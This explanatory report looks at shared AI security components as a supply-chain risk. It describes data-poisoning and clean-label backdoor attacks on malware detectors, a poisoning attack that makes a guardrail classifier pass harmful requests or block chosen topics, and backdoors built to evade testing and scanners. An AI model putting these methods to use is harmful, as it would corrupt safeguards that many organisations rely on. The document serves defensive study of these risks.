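# Shared AI security components as a supply-chain risk: how one compromise reaches many customers

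## What a shared AI security component is and how it reaches its customers

A shared AI security component is a product or service that many organisations get from the same vendor and that uses a machine-learning model, called a detection model, to classify files, messages, transactions or prompts as harmful or harmless. Ordinary software feeds items to the model and acts on the results. The vendor keeps both current through an update channel, which consists of the servers, keys and client software used to deliver new versions to customers. Because customers share all of these parts, a fault or an attack at the vendor can make many of their systems fail at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

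The recorded incidents concern the software and update channels around security and AI tools. Researchers have also corrupted detection models themselves, but in experiments.

### Three examples

An endpoint malware detector runs on laptops and servers ("endpoints") and inspects the files and programs on them. Examples include Microsoft Defender and CrowdStrike's Falcon. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that it reaches hundreds of millions of devices.

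A bank's fraud screen scores card payments as they happen so the bank can stop suspicious ones. The best-known product is also called Falcon but comes from a different company, the analytics firm FICO. FICO says it protects more than four billion payment cards and receives data from more than 10,000 institutions. Machine Learning Times describes a loop in which banks send FICO some 20 billion anonymised card transaction records a month, FICO trains the model on them, and each bank uses the trained model. Banks must contribute their data to use Falcon.

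A guardrail classifier is a detection model that screens a language model's inputs or outputs for problems such as leaks of private data or prompt injection, in which an outsider's text passes for instructions to the model. Fortune (2024) reported that Dropbox, Citi and a number of Fortune 100 companies used one such product, from the Zurich startup Lakera. Many of these classifiers never run on the customer's machines. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026) lists 17 tools. Five have an open-source edition, and the other twelve are commercial products or cloud services from companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare.

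### Two kinds of error

A detection model makes a false negative when it passes a harmful item as harmless, and a false positive when it flags a harmless item as harmful. Most models give each item a score, and the product blocks the item if the score reaches a threshold set by the vendor or customer. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

The best products rarely miss threats or raise false alarms in ordinary use. In its *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), the independent laboratory AV-Comparatives exposed each of 16 endpoint products to 200 live threats, such as malicious web addresses. Bitdefender missed none and SenseOn missed nine. Microsoft and VIPRE each missed two and raised no false alarms, while ManageEngine missed four and raised 16 false alarms. With 200 cases, one miss changes a score by half a percentage point, so the small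 gaps mean little. Elastic shows the trade-off between the two errors most clearly. With the malware threshold its vendor had set to "aggressive", it stopped every threat in this test and all 1,000 samples in a second one, but raised between 31 and 65 false alarms on uncommon and non-business software. AV-Comparatives limits how many false alarms a product can raise and still be certified, because a vendor could otherwise earn a high score by flagging too much.

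### One update, from sample to customer

The vendor pipeline covers the steps from collecting and labelling data to training, packaging and releasing a model. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) sorted attackers by what each can access. Their categories were meant for language-model systems, but most also apply to a malware detector. An update to such a detector runs roughly as follows.

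1. The vendor collects samples from customers' machines, from researchers and from commercial feeds. In the AV-Comparatives test, for instance, Microsoft's product ran with a setting that sends all samples back to Microsoft. Anyone who can put a file where the vendor will pick it up can influence this step, with no break-in at all.

2. Analysts and automated tools label each sample harmful or harmless. A dishonest employee or a compromised feed can change labels, and an outsider can design a file to earn the wrong one. Planting examples or labels in training data so that the trained model errs as the attacker wishes is data poisoning. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives as examples a malware detector that learns to pass malicious code and a fraud model that fails to detect fraudulent transactions.

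3. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until its verdicts match the labels. Engineers with access to the training servers can alter the code or the weights. If the vendor starts from somebody else's pretrained model, so can that model's publisher. At this step an attacker could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model err only when its input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. Poisoned data can plant one too.

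4. The vendor tests the new version on samples it held back from training. Someone who controls the test set or the pass mark can let a bad model through. A model with a backdoor may pass an honest test anyway, since the test samples are unlikely to contain the trigger.

5. A build system packages the weights with settings, libraries and the code that loads them. An intruder in that system can change any of these, and so can the maintainer of a library the vendor depends on. Nor is a model file always inert data: some formats, Python's pickle among them, can carry instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file.

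6. The vendor signs the package with a secret key, and the customer's software checks the signature before installing. Whoever holds the key, or can get a file onto the signing server, can make any package look genuine.

7. Client software on the customer's machines fetches the update. Some vendors use staged release, which means sending an update to a small share of customers first and widening only if nothing goes wrong. Customers can volunteer for the early group: in the AV-Comparatives test Bitdefender's product ran in the "fast ring" and CrowdStrike's took early-adopter builds. With a cloud service the vendor simply replaces the model behind the interface, and the customer has no file to inspect. An intruder on the update servers or in the cloud account can swap versions here. So can an administrator, who may also be able to block a return to the previous version.

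8. The installed product reports back what it saw and what it decided. These reports, the telemetry, supply samples for the next round. An attacker who controls one customer's machine, or who merely makes card payments, adds to them like everybody else.

An outsider can therefore reach the data at either end of the chain without breaking in, but needs access to the vendor or one of its suppliers to reach the steps in between. Because signing comes after training, a poisoned model leaves the vendor with a valid signature.

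### What a compromise can do to a customer

Security products tend to have more power over a customer's systems than the software they protect. A malware detector needs permission to inspect and kill programs so that it can stop hostile ones. In the configurations that AV-Comparatives published, Bitdefender's product scanned the memory of running processes and looked inside encrypted traffic, and ManageEngine's killed and quarantined whatever it classified as malicious. A fraud screen receives a bank's transaction records. A guardrail classifier reads every prompt, including any company documents pasted into it, and the software around it often holds access keys for the language model and other services.

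The first harm is a wrong verdict, in which the product lets through malware, a fraudulent payment or a hostile prompt, or blocks something the customer needs.

A second harm occurs when an attacker uses the component to get into the customer's systems, then runs code with the product's privileges or collects the secrets it can reach, as attackers did through Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner. The detection model may keep giving correct verdicts throughout.

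The third is loss of service. If a fraud screen goes down, the bank must either let payments through unscreened or delay them. Similarly, a company whose chatbot guardrail goes down must either run the chatbot without it or suspend the chatbot. In *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, a simulation of how one vendor's compromise might spread among banks, Leytes (2026) similarly distinguishes between attacks on availability, attacks on the model's integrity and theft of data.

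Any of these can also happen with no attacker at the vendor. While AV-Comparatives was running its tests, Trellix's product had an accidental fault that caused additional misses, and the company fixed it before the results came out. Attackers can also exploit a weakness in a product that nobody has altered. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe attackers who change the formatting, script or language of a prompt so that it keeps its meaning but gets past a guard model. To the customer, all of these may look like the same problem, a threat that got through, but they call for different remedies. Provenance, a checkable record of who made an artefact, from what and by what process, can help to expose tampering. It does nothing against evasion of an intact model, and a product with an accidental fault would still have a valid record showing that it came from the right vendor.

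### Why organisations share

A single bank sees only its own fraud. If a criminal tries a scheme at one bank and then at another, a model that learns from both may recognise the second attempt. FICO's *The Fraud Consortium* argues that nothing predicts card fraud as well as large numbers of other card transactions, and FICO claimed to draw on two-thirds of all the cards in the world. Microsoft likewise says that 84 trillion signals a day inform Defender. These are the sellers' own figures, but the argument for pooling data does not depend on them.

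The other reason is staff. Few banks or retailers can employ a team of malware analysts, and even large security companies have struggled to hire guardrail specialists. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* describes vendors buying guardrail startups, rather than building their own products, partly to get "PhD-level experts".

Independent evidence for the benefit of buying a detector rather than building one is limited. Fifteen of the 16 products in the AV-Comparatives test scored 98% or more against live threats, which would be hard for a home-made detector to match, but the test included no home-made detectors. Customers still seem persuaded. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of regulated firms, found that third parties supplied a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The Bank expected the share to keep rising as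 models grow more complex and outsourcing gets cheaper.

### How concentrated the markets are

Endpoint security has a few large vendors and many small ones. According to IT Channel Oxygen's *Gartner names 6 'leaders' in $18bn endpoint protection market. Who are they?* (2026), the analyst firm Gartner estimates that CrowdStrike and Microsoft together hold about 40% of the market. Microsoft, citing another analyst firm, IDC, puts its own share of "modern endpoint security" at 28.6% in 2024, up from 25.8% in 2023. Gartner and IDC may well define the market differently, so subtracting one figure from the other may not give CrowdStrike's share. IDC (2023) reported that the six largest vendors' share of corporate sales rose from 48.7% in 2021 to 55.2% in 2022. IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) describes the market as fragmented, with no single dominant vendor, because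 customers of different sizes have different needs, but it also reports that consolidation is growing.

However, market shares understate the dependence because they are calculated by product brand, and vendors license detection engines to one another. AV-Comparatives notes that Cisco, G Data, SenseOn and VIPRE all use Bitdefender's engine alongside their own protection features, and that Norton uses Avast's. Counting products that share an engine as one reduces the list from 16 to 11. A company that put Cisco's product on its servers and VIPRE's on its laptops to get two independent checks would be running the same engine on both. Bitdefender claims more than 180 licensees and says that 30% of the enterprise vendors AV-Comparatives analyses use its technology, which roughly fits the laboratory's list.

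Products that share an engine vary widely in how alike they behave. Avast and Norton had identical results on every measure AV-Comparatives published, but the five products with Bitdefender's engine missed between zero and nine of the 200 threats. The licensees' own layers and settings clearly affect the results, and some of those layers might catch what a corrupted engine let through.

The available figures cover more than fraud screens. In the Bank of England's survey, which covers AI of every kind, the top three providers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 55% of the vendors it surveyed use Amazon's cloud, as do 46% of the financial firms. Two fraud screens from unrelated companies may therefore run on the same infrastructure.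 In 2026 the Bank of England said that members of its AI Consortium, a forum of public bodies and private firms, were working on concentration risks, including those from third-party model providers.

Guardrail makers are numerous, but larger companies are buying them up. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map*, a vendor's own count, lists 466 AI-security companies, 237 of them in runtime protection and guardrails. Buyers have acquired 37 of the 466, including 20 in 2026. The map does not show how customers are divided among the makers. SentinelOne bought Prompt Security itself for about $250 million, one of eight deals that Forrester listed in the autumn of 2025, together worth more than $2 billion over 18 months. Check Point paid about $300 million for Lakera, CrowdStrike $260 million for Pangea and F5 $180 million for CalypsoAI. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to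 Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reported another purchase in August. Independent companies can still raise money, and *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reported one such round in September.

The acquisitions also bring different kinds of component under one owner. CrowdStrike's software already ran on endpoints when, in September 2026, the company launched a product that polices AI agents there. In November it announced that it would buy two more AI-security companies, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, and then Zscaler, whose software controls what users and programs may connect to. Otto (2026) reported the Zscaler deal in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*. About 8,000 Zscaler customers do not yet buy from CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's chief business officer told Otto, "We want to be the operating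 system of security," but denied that customers would need no other vendor. Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal*, reports that the deal is expected to close between August 2027 and January 2028. If shareholders and regulators approve it, a customer could then get its malware detector, its agent guardrail and its network access rules from a single supplier.

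## Corrupting the data a shared detector learns from

A malware detector becomes less accurate if its vendor doesn't update it. Attackers write new malware and honest developers change their programs, so a model trained on last year's files misjudges more and more new ones. Researchers call this concept drift. The remedy is to retrain on recent samples, which the vendor has to collect from outside because the useful ones are whatever other people have just released.

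*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes how such a vendor might work. A second model, the drift detector, picks out the new files that look least like the training data, and human analysts examine those. Analysts are expensive, so most of the experiments limit them to 500 files from a month's intake, which was 6,212 files in one dataset. The vendor also takes recent samples from threat-intelligence platforms where any user can upload a file, and it receives far too many to check each one for subtle changes.

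### Where the labels come from

A model needs labeled samples to learn from, and few firms can label hundreds of thousands of files by hand, so many use the verdicts of existing antivirus products. The main source is VirusTotal, a service that runs each uploaded file through more than 70 antivirus engines and gives subscribers access to the file and the verdicts. People who build training sets usually label a file as malware if about ten or more engines flag it, and as harmless if none or only a few do. EMBER, a public dataset that researchers use to train Windows malware detectors, got its labels from VirusTotal.

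Antivirus companies have borrowed one another's verdicts in much the same way. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) recounts an experiment that the Russian vendor Kaspersky publicised in 2010. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared the files dangerous. Kaspersky's own account is that it ran the experiment itself and uploaded 20 files. Boris Sharov, head of the rival Russian vendor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity about a similar test. Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told it they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of all the products did.

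A company that copies a competent rival's verdict usually gets the right answer, and its analysts can spend their time on files nobody has classified yet. But copying can also spread one vendor's wrong verdict to many others, so vendors' errors are likely to coincide.

### Making antivirus engines mislabel a file

If a company's labels come from antivirus engines, an attacker can corrupt its model without access to the company's systems. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Windows programs in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. Antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures, short patterns of bytes that occur in known malware, whereas a machine-learning detector uses properties of the whole file. Changing a few bytes can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while barely changing the properties the model uses.

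An attacker who wants a particular piece of malware to get through can submit altered copies that antivirus engines wrongly label as harmless. If a company that trains detectors later downloads those copies with their wrong labels, its model learns to treat similar files as harmless and then passes the original, unaltered malware. The same approach can make a detector flag a legitimate program. The attacker must be able to test files against the antivirus engines but doesn't need to know anything about the model or its owner.

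The experiment used 241,070 programs, half of them malware, along with 13 antivirus engines on the researchers' own machines and eight published detectors with widely different designs. On average, the researchers got an engine to pass 91% of the malware samples they altered. Making engines flag harmless programs was less reliable. It worked on ten of the 13 engines, with an average success rate of 86%, and failed on the other three.

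The poisoning test used 30 pieces of malware and 30 harmless programs that the detectors had classified correctly, and added between five and 100 mislabelled copies of each to the training data. A file counted as harmless only if none of the 13 engines flagged it. After training on five copies per target, the detectors misclassified 56% of the original targets. With 100 copies, they misclassified 92% (97% of the malware and 88% of the harmless programs). In a separate test on single files, 100 copies made all eight detectors classify the WannaCry ransomware as harmless and the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus product as malware.

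The detectors' average F1 score, which combines missed threats and false alarms in one number, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points from 97.43%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the corruption.

The paper's poisoning rate of 0.06% is the share of the training data needed for each target. For all 60 targets together, the poison made up 3.7% of the data. An attacker who wants to get just one file past the detector, which seems the more likely aim, would need only the smaller amount.

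The researchers also tried 60 altered files on VirusTotal itself. The 30 honest programs went from no detections to an average of 26, when about ten are usually enough for a file to be labelled malware. The 30 pieces of malware went from 52 detections to 29, so a company using the same rule would still have labelled them correctly. Yang, Wang and colleagues had designed the alterations around 13 engines. They think slightly larger changes would cover all 70 or so, but they did not demonstrate it. On present evidence, an outsider can get honest software mislabelled on the real service, but getting malware labelled harmless has worked only in the laboratory.

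*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of Android apps, used only legitimate software. The researchers added a small piece of known malware, which does nothing when the app runs, to each of 160 apps and uploaded them to VirusTotal. All 160 were flagged, on average by 13 of 62 engines. As a good control, the researchers also repackaged and submitted more than 20,000 apps without the malware, and no engine flagged any of them. Unlike the Windows attack, their method depends on hiding the malware in a part of the app that common machine-learning detectors ignore, which is a weakness because a vendor could start reading that part.

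To avoid polluting VirusTotal further, Lan and colleagues simulated the effect on training, using about 40,000 apps and five models. They added five mislabelled variants of TikTok, or 0.015% of the training data. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, four of the models then flagged the real TikTok in every run, and the fifth did so in 80% of runs. With a stricter threshold that allowed 0.1%, three models still flagged TikTok in 60% to 90% of runs after five variants. Another needed 500 variants before it flagged TikTok in every run, and the last never flagged it, even after 1,000.

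### Narrow errors are easier to cause than broad ones

Lan and colleagues also tried to reduce the detectors' overall performance. They write in their introduction that 1% poisoning can cut performance by 15%, but their detailed results on the large dataset show smaller drops for most models. At the strict threshold, the detection rate fell by between one and four percentage points for four of the five models. It fell by about 12 points for the neural network, whose results varied by more than that from run to run.

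Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, found little effect even with a much higher share of poisoned data. They replaced 10% of a small training set with files altered to fool a detector. The detection rate, 62% beforehand, changed by less than three percentage points and sometimes rose. In a larger test, altered clean files cut detection by one to two points more than altered malware did. Kozák and Jureček acknowledge that the weak starting model makes small differences hard to interpret, but a change this small would do a vendor little harm, even though the attacker controlled a tenth of the training data. The danger is attacks aimed at a few chosen files, because they need less poisoned data and don't change the average detection rate.

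### Poison with the right label

Careful labelling would stop the attacks on TikTok and on the Windows programs, but not a clean-label backdoor, in which every label is correct. The attacker gives harmless programs the same combination of properties, which serves as the trigger, and leaves them where the vendor will collect them. The vendor correctly labels them harmless, so the model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a harmless file and later classifies malware that carries it as harmless.

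Severi and colleagues introduced a version of this attack on malware detectors in 2021. They chose the trigger's properties using explanation scores, which estimate how far each property of a file pushes the model towards one verdict or the other. The attacker must also choose values for those properties, and Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) tested how much that choice matters in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*. They poisoned 1% of the training data, then measured how much of the malware carrying the trigger got through and how much of the poison was found by Isolation Forest, a standard filter that looks for samples that are easy to separate from the rest. The table gives results for four ways of choosing values, on the 2018 and 2024 versions of EMBER.

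| Values chosen for the trigger | Malware passed, 2018 | Poison found, 2018 | Malware passed, 2024 | Poison found, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmless-looking values that occur together (a 2021 method) | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Values with little influence on the verdict that occur together | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| Values near the top of the usual range | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |

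Rare values make a strong trigger because they appear almost nowhere else in the data, which is also why the filter finds them. Utomo and colleagues describe a trade-off between effect and detectability, but it looks weak in their own figures. On the 2024 data, an attacker who switched from rare values to the third method would have succeeded almost as often and hidden nine-tenths of the poison. A filter based on clustering did better, finding between 27% and 44% of the poison from the last two methods in the table, while one called Spectral Signature did worse, finding less than 10%.

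These results assume a capable attacker. The success rates in the table come from placing the trigger in harmless files that already resembled malware. When the researchers chose the files at random, no method got more than 18% of the malware through on the 2024 data. They also calculated the trigger from the vendor's own training data, and they changed numbers in a dataset rather than building working programs. Yang, Lie and Papernot gave their attacker only a tenth of the training data and allowed changes only to the 17 of 2,381 properties that somebody could alter without breaking a program. Still, 100 poisoned samples got between 87% and 100% of triggered malware past a simple classifier. Full access to the data helps but does not seem to be essential.

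### Guardrails that learn from new attacks

Guardrail classifiers go out of date even faster than malware detectors, because anyone can invent a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get a language model to break its safety rules. A framework called Rapid Response is meant to help vendors keep up. When someone notices that a jailbreak got past the classifier, a separate language model writes several variants of it, and the vendor trains the classifier on those. A few examples can therefore change the classifier a lot, even if they are poisoned.

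In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a research copy of this process and attacked it. Anthropic uses the framework in some of its safeguards, according to the paper, but the experiments did not involve a deployed product. The classifier was Llama Guard 4, which Meta publishes. Its training set had 6,000 samples, half of them variants of jailbreaks and half ordinary requests from real users. The attacker could only submit jailbreaks, and could not change the labels or the ordinary requests. Each submission produced about three training samples, so to poison 1% of the set, the attacker had to submit 18 of the 900 jailbreaks in the collection.

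One aim was to make the classifier block harmless requests. Before poisoning, it blocked almost none of the test questions. After 1% of its training data was poisoned to target multiple-choice questions, it blocked all of them, along with 22% of questions in plain text. An attack on questions about professional law made it block 98% of them. Across attacks on five subjects, it blocked an average of 78% of questions on the targeted subject and 5% of those on other subjects, although the figure for high-school biology was only 47% when that was the target. An attack on requests that mentioned ChatGPT made it block at least 95% of them, but fewer than 20% of those that mentioned a rival. Such an attack could make a chatbot useless for one company's customers or one profession while the vendor's overall figures stayed normal.

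The other aim was to get harmful requests through, which ought to be harder for someone who can add only material that the vendor labels unsafe. Huang and colleagues did it by relying on what the unsafe examples left out. If an ordinary topic appears in the safe examples but never in similar unsafe ones, the classifier can come to treat the topic as a sign of safety. At 1% poisoning, adding the most effective trigger to plainly harmful requests got 96% of them through, and a reworded trigger that had never appeared in the training data worked just as well. Results were more mixed for elaborate jailbreaks. Another trigger got 73% of plainly harmful requests through, but only between 22% and 66% of those using two common types of jailbreak, and none of those using a third type until the researchers lengthened the trigger.

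How far this carries over to a commercial guardrail depends partly on numbers that vendors do not publish. In the experiment, the attacker supplied 2% of the jailbreaks. If a vendor collects thousands of new jailbreaks, an attacker would have to supply proportionately more to reach the same share, while a vendor that reacts to a handful could be easier to influence than the research copy. The backdoor does not depend on the variant-writing step, because it also worked when the researchers put poisoned samples directly into the training data of Llama Guard 4 and a much smaller Meta classifier.

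### Does filtering the training data work?

All of these attacks work only if the vendor accepts what the attacker submits. In the malware studies, the researchers put the poison directly into the training set. A real vendor may trace where a file came from, discard duplicates, scan the file again some weeks later or have an analyst look at it. Yang, Wang and colleagues say they tested none of these checks. Their success rates therefore measure how often the poison works once it is in the training set, not the chance that an attack on a given company will succeed.

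They tested six published defences that look for suspicious samples or limit how much any one part of the data can influence the model. Most of these removed the 5% of samples that looked most suspicious. None came close to stopping the attack, which succeeded 92% of the time with no defence and between 82% and 87% of the time with one. The filters look for samples that stand out, but the poisoned samples barely differ from normal files.

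Lan and colleagues had a similar problem with a filter that compares each sample's label with those of its nearest neighbours. The poisoned variants were one another's nearest neighbours, so their labels agreed. At the looser threshold, with 100 variants of TikTok in the data, the attack still worked in at least 90% of runs on all five models. The strict threshold stopped the attack on some models, but malware detection fell further than any vendor would accept, in one case from 56% to 9%.

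Removing near-identical files is more promising. Yang, Wang and colleagues propose capping the number of similar files or reducing their weight in training, since the attack depends on many copies of each target. They did not test this, and their results suggest the cap would have to be below five. Five copies per target still produced errors on more than half of the targets, and five variants were enough to make most of the Android models misclassify TikTok. A cap that low would also discard a lot of legitimate data, because developers release many nearly identical versions of the same program.

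Better labels should help as well. A vendor can run a doubtful file in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no damage. A legitimate app with inactive malware inside will behave like any other legitimate app there, so the vendor can label it accordingly. Lan and colleagues also note that a vendor can keep a list of correctly signed apps and trust those, because altering an app breaks its developer's digital signature. Neither check would catch a clean-label backdoor, because its files really are harmless.

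A drift detector may offer some unintended protection against poisoning. Yang, Lie and Papernot studied attacks that must fool the classifier and also avoid being flagged as unusual for analysts to examine. With some drift detectors, adding more poison made the attack less successful. These detectors compress each file into a short summary that they must be able to use to rebuild it. As the number of poisoned files grew, the model had to spread them out to tell them apart. This moved malware with the trigger further from normal harmless files and made it look more unusual. The effect depends on the detector's design, and a vendor could not count on an attacker adding too much poison.

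Huang and colleagues tested two defences for guardrails. In the first, a language model inspected every submitted jailbreak before the vendor used it. It missed 10% of the poisoned submissions, and up to 24% of one kind, while wrongly rejecting 4% of the clean ones. At a 10% miss rate, an attacker who needed 18 submissions to get through would have to send about 175, and the 157 rejected ones would be hard for a vendor to overlook. The inspection therefore looks more useful as an alarm than its miss rate suggests. The second defence, cleaning the rejected submissions for reuse, worked badly, with 35% coming out empty and 56% still containing traces of the attack.

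The other defence replaced the model that writes the variants with one trained to resist manipulation. The share of legal questions blocked fell from 98% to zero. This is the best result for any defence in these studies, but it comes from a single test against a fixed attack. Huang and colleagues expect an attacker who adapted to the new model to do better.

### Recorded cases

The closest thing to a confirmed attack dates from 2012, when, according to Kaspersky Lab (2015), an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false positives at several vendors, including Kaspersky. Leading vendors met privately about it in Berlin in October 2013 but never established who was responsible. Reuters reported that Kaspersky's product had flagged files from the internet companies Tencent and Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Microsoft, Avast and AVG also confirmed that faked malware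 had fooled them, according to DV Hardware's summary of the Reuters story.

Unnamed former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky Lab ran such a campaign against its rivals, which the company denied. The scale of the damage is also unclear. Security executives told Reuters that antivirus products raise false alarms for many reasons and that vendors catch many of them after only a few customers notice.

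DV Hardware reported that by 2015 vendors had become less willing to accept a rival's verdict and false positives had become less of a problem. That caution should make simple copying harder to exploit, but it would not have stopped the later VirusTotal experiments, in which the engines could react to malicious patterns in the files without copying another engine's verdict.

A second case, which McAfee researchers reported, involves ransomware. AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, describes a batch of VirusTotal samples that somebody made by running one original through a code-rewriting tool. Many of the variants would not run but still received the original's label. A copy of an earlier entry, hosted by Hack Liberty, adds that several vendors adopted the label and that this poisoned the machine-learning models that identify the ransomware family, but it lists no source.

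In both cases, harmless or broken files were labelled as malware, which is less dangerous than malware being labelled as harmless. The 2012 false positives could have come from copied verdicts or new signatures, without any model being retrained. The ransomware entries are good evidence that somebody planted strange files but weak evidence that a detector learned anything from them, because they include no measurements of any vendor's model before and after.

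## Hiding a change in the model or in the files around it

An insider or an upstream supplier can alter the finished model directly, or alter only the code and settings that ship with it, without waiting for the vendor to collect poisoned samples.

### A model that passes its tests

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is an early demonstration of what a dishonest supplier can do. In its scenario, a customer pays a contractor to train an image classifier. The customer specifies the network's design, holds back some labelled images and accepts the model only if it does well enough on them. The contractor never sees those images but otherwise controls the training.

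The researchers acted as the contractor, using 8,612 images of American traffic signs. A model trained without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy. Three models with backdoors scored between 87.1% and 90.2% on ordinary images, which a customer would probably accept. But when a stop sign carried a small trigger sticker, all three classified it as a speed-limit sign more than 90% of the time.

Retraining doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor, so a vendor that adapts somebody else's pretrained model can inherit it. Gu and colleagues took a model with a backdoor and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary images, slightly better than that of a model retrained from one without a backdoor, but 61.6% on images with the trigger. When, before retraining, they strengthened the neurons that responded to the trigger, accuracy fell to 45.1% on images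 with the trigger, but also to 68.3% on ordinary images.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These models passed because nobody tested them with the trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases even a much more thorough examination would not reveal a backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by very slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

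In the first result, the bank can query the model as often as it likes but can't look inside. The company adds a hidden check that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's normal verdict. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so without it no efficient test can find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The method works on any classifier. Its only assumption, which most of modern cryptography shares, is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

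An engineer who opened the model might notice the signature check, because the researchers made no effort to hide it. Their second result gives the bank everything: the weights, the design of the network and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of classifier based on random Fourier features, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) ) ).

Here x is the input. The training program picks the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company runs exactly the program the bank asked for, on the bank's own data, but rigs the random numbers. They still look random, but adding the secret key to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum and therefore the verdict. To tell the rigged numbers from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve lattice problems of the kind that some modern encryption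 relies on. The key in this version is the same for every input, which is a weakness for the attacker because anyone who sees one triggered input can reuse the trick.

The theorems show that a clean test result does not prove that a model has no backdoor, but neither shows that someone could hide a backdoor from a full inspection of a typical commercial detector. The first covers any model, but shows only that querying the model would not reveal the backdoor. The second covers only this classifier and a similar network with one hidden layer, whose first layer keeps its initial random values. Deep networks adjust all their layers during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive that. An attacker also has to make the small change without breaking the input, which is easy with the digits of a loan request but harder with a program that must still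 run.

Ordinary data poisoning that works only through wrong labels can't produce a backdoor with this kind of protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender who has the weights, and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule that sets the backdoor off. The model learned that rule from the attacker's poisoned examples, so the defender can learn it through the same kind of training. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, because the model couldn't learn it either.

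Kaneko also tested this on four language models. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, neither side did better than chance. The proof doesn't cover backdoors that someone writes into the weights or the random numbers, so an insider can hide a backdoor in ways that an outsider who only corrupts labels can't. It also doesn't cover clean-label backdoors, because they need no wrong labels. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, up to 10,000 in these experiments, and a vendor usually has none before an attack.

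### What backdoor scanners find and miss

Most attackers will probably use cruder backdoors than Goldwasser's, and scanners can find many of the cruder ones. The American intelligence research agency IARPA announced a programme on the problem, TrojAI, in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the scanner has others to compare, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for the change to an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models got larger. Methods that worked on images often failed on text.

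The scores also depended on how reliable the backdoors were. In one round, the language models had backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and the best scanners from four teams separated clean and altered models perfectly. The evaluators then tried those scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. In the worst case, the results were about as good as guessing. This isn't a general rule, since weaker backdoors made little difference in an earlier round with question-answering models. But it is worrying for malware detection, because someone who sends out thousands of copies of a malicious file doesn't need every copy to get through.

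A positive result can also be hard to interpret. Models sometimes learn a false shortcut on their own, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit it much like a planted trigger. A scanner may therefore find a real weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues also report that no method reliably removes a backdoor without damaging the model, and they consider large language models an unsolved problem.

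Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner looks for backdoors in language models. It tries to get a model to reproduce poisoned examples it memorised in training, then looks for text that recurs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%. The scanner may also have trouble when a backdoor is triggered by meaning rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by a particular subject and tone. Only one of the 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor.

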